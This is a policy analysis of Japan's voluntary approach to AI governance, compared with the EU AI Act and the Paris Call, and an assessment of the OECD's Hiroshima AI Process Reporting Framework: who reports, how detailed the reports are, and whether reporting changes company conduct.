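Heikkilä's estimate that the Act leaves 80 to 85% of systems alone is consistent with Iida's earlier claim about most AI in Europe, and both men used this to make the Act look compatible with innovation. But the most capable models are a tiny share of any such count.

Suppose companies in the EU run 1,000 AI systems that all rely on the same five general-purpose models, and that 850 of the systems (85%) do harmless jobs such as sorting emails or suggesting recipes. The Act leaves those 850 systems alone but places duties on the developers of all five models. A dangerous flaw in one model may reach every system, including the harmless ones.

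The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk, which triggers extra duties, including one to protect the model against theft. The number of systems the Act leaves unregulated therefore has little bearing on how strictly it treats advanced AI systems.

### The Act's timetable

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. In November 2025, before the largest group took effect, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards were not ready.

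| Duties | Date in the original Act | Latest date in the Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | No change |
| Main duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | No change |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

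Defenders of soft law can fairly cite this proposal, because under the later dates a job applicant would wait more than six years from the Commission's first draft for the Act's safeguards on hiring tools. The proposal also shows that legislators can revise binding rules when they have to, though slowly. It supports Iida's side much less on advanced AI systems, because it left the main duties for general-purpose models unchanged.

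### The Council of Europe treaty

Japan prefers soft law at home, but it has joined international talks on binding rules. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, began work on AI in 2019 and later negotiated a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Japan took part as an observer, and Iida's 2022 slides list him as a member of the committee. The slides' title refers to Japan's position in the talks, but the slides give only background, so he presumably explained the position aloud. He stresses in them that the G20 principles of 2019 were non-binding, and he describes the fines and advance checks in the EU's draft law.

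Japan's later actions are clearer. The Council of Europe adopted the treaty in May 2024, and Japan signed it in February 2025, three months before passing its AI law. The treaty requires countries that ratify it to assess AI's risks to human rights and to provide remedies for people whose rights are violated. Its obligations apply fully to public authorities, but for private companies each country may either apply them directly or take other appropriate measures. A government could argue that guidelines and existing laws are enough. This flexibility fits Iida's idea of shared aims and different methods very well, but it also means the treaty does little to settle whether voluntary rules restrain an unwilling company.

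### When a company declines

Suppose a foreign developer offers a model in Japan that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. The guidelines advise testing the model for misuse before release, but the developer declines and will not explain why.

Japanese officials could study the case and give advice. The developer would then be in breach of its duty to cooperate, but the 2025 law imposes no further consequence. If a criminal used the model to attack a hospital, the police could pursue the criminal, and the hospital could try to sue the developer under general law. All of this would come after the harm. Revising the guidance faster doesn't solve the problem, because the developer can decline the new version as easily as the old.

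In the EU, the AI Office could demand the developer's documents, evaluate the model, and require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. It could also recommend that the Commission fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer could not simply refuse, though a determined one might still delay or leave the European market. The AI Office also has to find enough skilled staff to use these powers well.

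In July 2025 Meta declined to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The AI Act still applies to Meta, so it only gave up an easier way of demonstrating compliance. A company that ignores the Hiroshima code faces no comparable law unless it operates somewhere that has one.

Defenders of soft law can reasonably reply that few serious companies will refuse to follow it, because they need their systems to work. Ansgar Koene of the consultancy EY told Iida's panel in Norway that organisations were moving AI from trials into critical operations, where a failure could hurt their customers or stop their own work. They therefore want good governance for their own sake. This argument is persuasive for a bank or a factory, but less so for a model developer whose customers are satisfied while other people bear the danger. Guidance helps companies that want to behave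 well but are unsure how, and they may be the majority. However, penalties are needed mainly for the companies that refuse, and soft law can do little to those companies beyond bad publicity and the threat of future legislation.

### The Paris meeting and the plan for penalties

By late 2026 the Japanese government was speaking about risk more urgently than Iida had. On 6 November it announced an emergency cybersecurity package after a wave of attacks (ABC News, *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks*, 2026). Three days later Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi joined a French-hosted meeting on AI security by video. According to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), the prime minister named cyberattacks and loss of control as new security challenges and called international cooperation essential. Takaichi also wanted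 countries to discuss how to promote innovation while dealing with risks, and repeated Japan's aim of hosting an AI summit soon.

Japan did not sign the Paris Call, the declaration that came out of the meeting. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as signatories. Ten companies also signed, including Japan's Sakana AI. The declaration remained open to others. Ziegler's *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (2026) reported that Takaichi had called for better regulation without signing.

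Much of the text should have suited Japan. It cites the Hiroshima process first among the efforts it builds on, and it calls for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework", which is close to Iida's language. But it goes further than the Hiroshima code by committing signatories to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent third-party evaluation. Japan's 2025 law provides no way to enforce such a commitment.

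That may be why Japan stayed out, but the list of signatories makes this explanation less certain. Canada and France were the only G7 members to sign, so Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States stayed out too. Japan also had no quarrel with France. In April, President Macron had welcomed Takaichi's plan to host a summit, and the two leaders had agreed to promote international governance along the lines of the Hiroshima process (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The Call is not a binding treaty either. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it lacks teeth.

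The plan to add penalties to Japan's law, reported less than three weeks after the meeting, matters more for the dispute over soft law. Supporters of agile governance can say that the cycle is working, since the government tried a light law, watched the results and is now correcting it. Critics can answer that the government has conceded their main point, that some companies will not act without a sanction. They could both be right. The effect will depend on what the penalties are for. A fine for refusing to give officials information would fix the weakest part of the agile cycle and leave most of the guidance voluntary. A fine for releasing an advanced model without adequate testing would bring Japan's approach much closer to the EU's, and Iida would then be explaining an approach that is partly binding.

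## Whether voluntary reporting works

Any penalties that Japan adds will apply under Japanese law. The Code of Conduct has none of its own and relies on publicity. At a University of Tokyo event in November 2025, Iida said the G7 created the Reporting Framework to get companies to follow the Code in practice. He explained that companies describe their own efforts, and users, markets and policymakers are meant to learn about safety from the reports. The trust that companies earn this way is then meant to bring them business.

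Voluntary reporting is therefore the main test of Iida's position. It can let governments improve the conduct of AI developers without passing a law, but only if important companies take part, their reports contain enough information, and someone acts on those reports.

### How an organisation reports

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out most of the procedure:

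1. An organisation confirms that it is eligible. It must have its base in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or another jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD AI Principles.
2. It answers an online questionnaire, which in the first version had 39 questions in seven sections.
3. It attests that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge.
4. The OECD checks that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work.
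5. The OECD publishes the answers in full and lists the organisation on its website under the "HAIP Brand", after the initials of the Hiroshima AI Process.
6. The organisation reports again within 12 months.

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* is a questionnaire, and most of its sections relate to several of the Code's 11 actions. In the first section, organisations explain how they classify risks, how they test a system before it leaves development, and whether they use outside experts. Later questions cover topics such as protecting unreleased models from theft, sharing information about incidents and labelling AI-generated content. The last section covers social benefits, including education and the UN's development goals.

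Most answers are free text of any length. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that the form takes three to four hours, depending on how easily an organisation can gather the information. At the November event, a manager from the telecoms company KDDI recommended a shortcut he had used, which was to replace "your organization" in the questions with the company's name, have ChatGPT help draft the answers, and then check them with colleagues.

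Nobody is responsible for checking whether the answers are true. The OECD states that it "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", and that a listing is not an endorsement or a certificate. It may remove an organisation that gave false information or acted differently from its report, but losing a place on a web page is a mild punishment, and someone else, such as an employee or a journalist, would usually have to discover the problem first.

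### One answer about testing

The question about testing relates to the Code's first action, on reducing risks. OpenAI answered it in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) by describing its red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and had access to versions of the model over several months. It also named outside bodies that had tested its models, including the British and American AI safety institutes and two independent labs, METR and Apollo.

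This information is useful because the numbers are specific and METR or Apollo could contradict OpenAI if it had misdescribed their work. But the answer omits the testers' findings and whether any of them delayed the launch. For details, readers must follow links to documents that OpenAI published with its models. GPT-4o was also an old example, since it had been on the market for eleven months.

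In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Anthropic answers the same question with one sentence directing readers to its online Transparency Hub. Most of the report's other answers are similar. The hub may well contain more than a questionnaire could hold, but Anthropic updated it in July 2026, so readers who follow the links now cannot be sure what the company was describing in April 2025. The OECD checks only whether the links work, so it would not catch this problem.

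Anthropic was not unusual in relying on outside links. Bogen and colleagues found that a third of the first 24 reports used them extensively. They also noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny, which had the resources to answer in detail, sometimes gave less detail than smaller companies.

### Who has reported

The OECD tested a draft of the questionnaire in 2024, and the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) gives the number of participants. Since then the framework has grown as follows:

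| Date | Event | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | Pilot | 20 organisations from 10 countries |
| 7 February 2025 | Launch | 13 leading developers named as having pledged to report |
| April 2025 | First reports | 19 organisations |
| End of 2025 | End of the first year | 25 reports |
| 28 May 2026 | Version 2.0 | More than 50 organisations pledged |
| End of November 2026 | Latest count | 60 reports from 44 organisations |

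Official counts of first-round reports differ slightly. The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications gives 19, which matches the list of names in the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. Iida's slides give 20, probably because TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, filed at the end of May. The OECD now refers to 25 reports in its analysis of the first round, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, but the abstract gives 20. The other five came in after the analysis was published.

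Meta, xAI and Mistral AI are missing from the latest list of reports published by the OECD. Mistral was among the organisations that pledged in May to use version 2.0, according to the OECD (2026), and only about 20 of those had reported by the end of November. No Chinese developer is on the list either. China falls outside the eligible groups, so its companies cannot take part.

Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 have reported again, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. That is a respectable rate for a voluntary scheme, although the second reports from companies that first filed in April 2025 are dated October 2026, almost 18 months later. The change of version may explain some of the delay. The other nine organisations, including Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, are now past the 12-month limit.

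Most of the growth has come from organisations that do not build the most capable models. Of the 19 newcomers in 2026, Cohere is the only prominent developer of general-purpose models. The rest include the Paris transport operator RATP and a marketplace for freelancers. Ten of the newcomers are French, and France held the G7 presidency that year. Nine of the first 24 reports came from Japan, where the process began. This pattern suggests that government encouragement has done more than customer demand to recruit organisations. Iida's explanation probably gives that encouragement too little weight.

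### The Friends Group and its partners

Governments in the Friends Group voluntarily support the spirit of the Hiroshima process, according to *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Joining does not require a government to write the Code into law or make its companies report.

Iida chaired the group's first in-person meeting, in Tokyo on 27 and 28 February 2025. About 40 countries and regions attended, according to *広島ＡＩプロセス等の国際動向* (2025), by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Its purposes included teaching officials from developing countries about AI policy and bringing more developers into the Reporting Framework to make the Code effective.

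The Tokyo meeting also launched a Partners' Community of companies and international organisations. Its 16 founding members included Google, OpenAI, the World Bank and SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. Partners attend meetings and inform member governments, but they take on no financial or other obligations.

The Friends Group had 60 member countries and regions by February 2026, when Takaichi announced that an Indian AI company had joined the partners. By the second meeting, in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March, there were 66 members and 38 partners, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. Although membership had grown, fewer countries attended than a year earlier. Takemi, in *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue*, counts 190 participants from 35 countries and regions.

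Iida had hoped that the March meeting would help get companies all over the world to use the framework. So far, the reports come from 11 countries, none of them in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. The eligibility conditions are part of the reason. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues found that these conditions might prevent organisations in 13 Friends Group countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, from filing a report, even though those countries' governments had endorsed the process.

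Even some members of the Partners' Community doubt that voluntary measures are enough. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group that joined in 2025, welcomed the first reports as a step towards accountability. In the same statement, it urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law, arguing that voluntary commitments would not give people enough legal protection.

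### Whether readers can compare the reports

According to the OECD's analysis of the first 20 reports, many organisations test their systems by attacking them, and some developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger companies pay more attention to risks to society. Watermarks and similar tools for marking AI content are less common, and mostly still being trialled at larger firms. In an announcement, the OECD (2025) concluded that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. But the evidence was the organisations' own descriptions, which the OECD had not verified.

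The reports are also hard to compare. The first 24 ran from 9 to 60 pages. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, which put AI systems into use, while the others combined perspectives or took a different approach. Bogen and colleagues found few figures, such as error rates, and most reports did not clearly separate existing measures from planned ones. A customer reading that a company "conducts regular safety reviews" might therefore not know whether any had taken place.

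Defenders of the framework reply that this flexibility allowed Microsoft and a South Korean school to take part in the same scheme. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) also welcomed a common format that would help people compare companies, with reporting left to each organisation's discretion. Comparability and discretion are hard to combine. Version 2.0 is a reasonable attempt, since it gives model developers, application developers and deployers separate sets of questions and makes the answers more structured. It should make reports from similar companies easier to compare, but it does not make them easier to verify.

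In the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, participating companies strongly object to ranking their reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part. This concern is reasonable, because a company that admits a gap in its safeguards might score worse than one that hides the gap in vague language. But Iida's argument depends on customers and investors rewarding the more careful company, and they can't do that without some way to compare companies.

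Outsiders can make such comparisons if the documents are specific enough. Papadatos (2025), of SaferAI, helped score the safety frameworks that 12 companies published after the Seoul summit, using 65 criteria from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They measure what companies have written down and committed to, so a company could behave better or worse than its score. Still, the low scores are a reason not to treat the existence of a safety document as evidence of strong safeguards.

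### What companies gain from reporting

The best evidence in favour of reporting concerns its effects inside companies. A team led by Arisa Ema at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first participants, seven Japanese and four American. Ema (2025), in *広島AIプロセス(HAIP)報告枠組みとは？*, a Japanese slide deck from July, lists the audiences they wrote for, including regulators, business customers, shareholders, job applicants and their own staff. Several months later, eight companies spoke about their experience at the event where Iida described the framework's purpose. The employee in charge of AI governance at ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, who had done the job alone since 2020, said the questions had revealed things he had been missing. Rakuten, a large internet company, said writing the report had given separate departments a shared understanding of the company's AI work.

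These accounts are believable, and a law with a fixed checklist might not have produced the same conversations. But all 11 interviewees had chosen to report, so their accounts cannot explain why Meta has not. Ema's team also promotes the scheme. It wrote a Japanese handbook for companies that want to report, and ABEJA said it joined largely because Ema approached it. Iida was on the panel that discussed the interview results in July, but the slides do not record his remarks.

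There is less evidence of pressure from outside. NTT, the Japanese telecoms group, told the November event that it was receiving more enquiries from institutional investors as it publicised its work on AI governance. This comes closest to supporting the market side of Iida's argument. But enquiries need not lead to investment, and NTT had been speaking at events as well as filing a report, so the report may not have caused the interest.

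Many potential readers do not know the framework well. Bogen and colleagues surveyed 110 people, including researchers, developers and policymakers, and about half had heard of it but did not know it in detail. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack, so the figure does not represent the whole field, but people contacted that way are probably better informed than the average customer. The researchers' institution, Brookings, receives money from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the researchers has since joined Amazon's cloud business. Their findings are critical, so these ties do not seem to have softened them much.

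Satoshi Kurihara, a professor at Keio University, raised a more basic doubt in his closing remarks at the November event. He said that the strongest companies lead in technology while weaker players such as Japan and the EU write the rules, and that there is no guarantee a company that wins the race will follow them. He still wanted the voluntary work to continue, and hoped that Japan might one day lead in making rules.

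Reporting could also prepare the way for stronger rules, and some companies expect it to. NEC's representative said the company joined partly because the framework might influence later Japanese policy, and it wanted a say in the design. If Japan adds penalties to its AI law, officials will already have a set of questions and a group of companies used to answering them. Even without a new law, a company that makes a false public statement may face legal action for misleading customers or investors. Vague answers carry less of that risk, so cautious legal departments have a reason to prefer them.

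### What would show a change in conduct

Takemi, who advises the Japanese government, defends the process as a "learning loop", in which reports led to an OECD analysis and feedback led to version 2.0. This is good evidence that the OECD learned how to improve its questionnaire, but it doesn't show that any developer became more careful.

Suppose a company reported in 2025 that it had no outside testing for cyberattack capabilities, and in 2026 that an independent lab now tests every major model before release. The change would be stronger evidence that reporting works if the lab confirmed it and internal records showed that preparing the first report had prompted it. The evidence would be stronger still if the company had made a sacrifice for the testing, such as delaying a launch. Researchers would also need to rule out other causes, such as the EU's duties for general-purpose models, which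 took effect between the two reports and could easily explain the same change. A comparison with Meta or xAI would help, since they face many of the same laws and competitors but have not filed Hiroshima reports.

None of the published evaluations contains a case like this. They were mostly too early to find one, because they covered only first reports. Sixteen organisations have now filed twice, so their reports can be compared, though the new questionnaire will make it harder to match old answers with new ones. The OECD plans another review and asked organisations to report by 1 September 2026 to be included. Bogen and colleagues had already recommended that companies describe how their governance has changed over time, name any outside auditors, and report what those auditors found.

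Evidence about harm is the hardest to obtain. Partnership on AI reviewed 13 model providers and found that they had improved at documenting how people use their models, but not at documenting harms and serious incidents (AIhub, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026). Without a public record of incidents, outsiders cannot check whether the companies with the best reports also have the fewest incidents.
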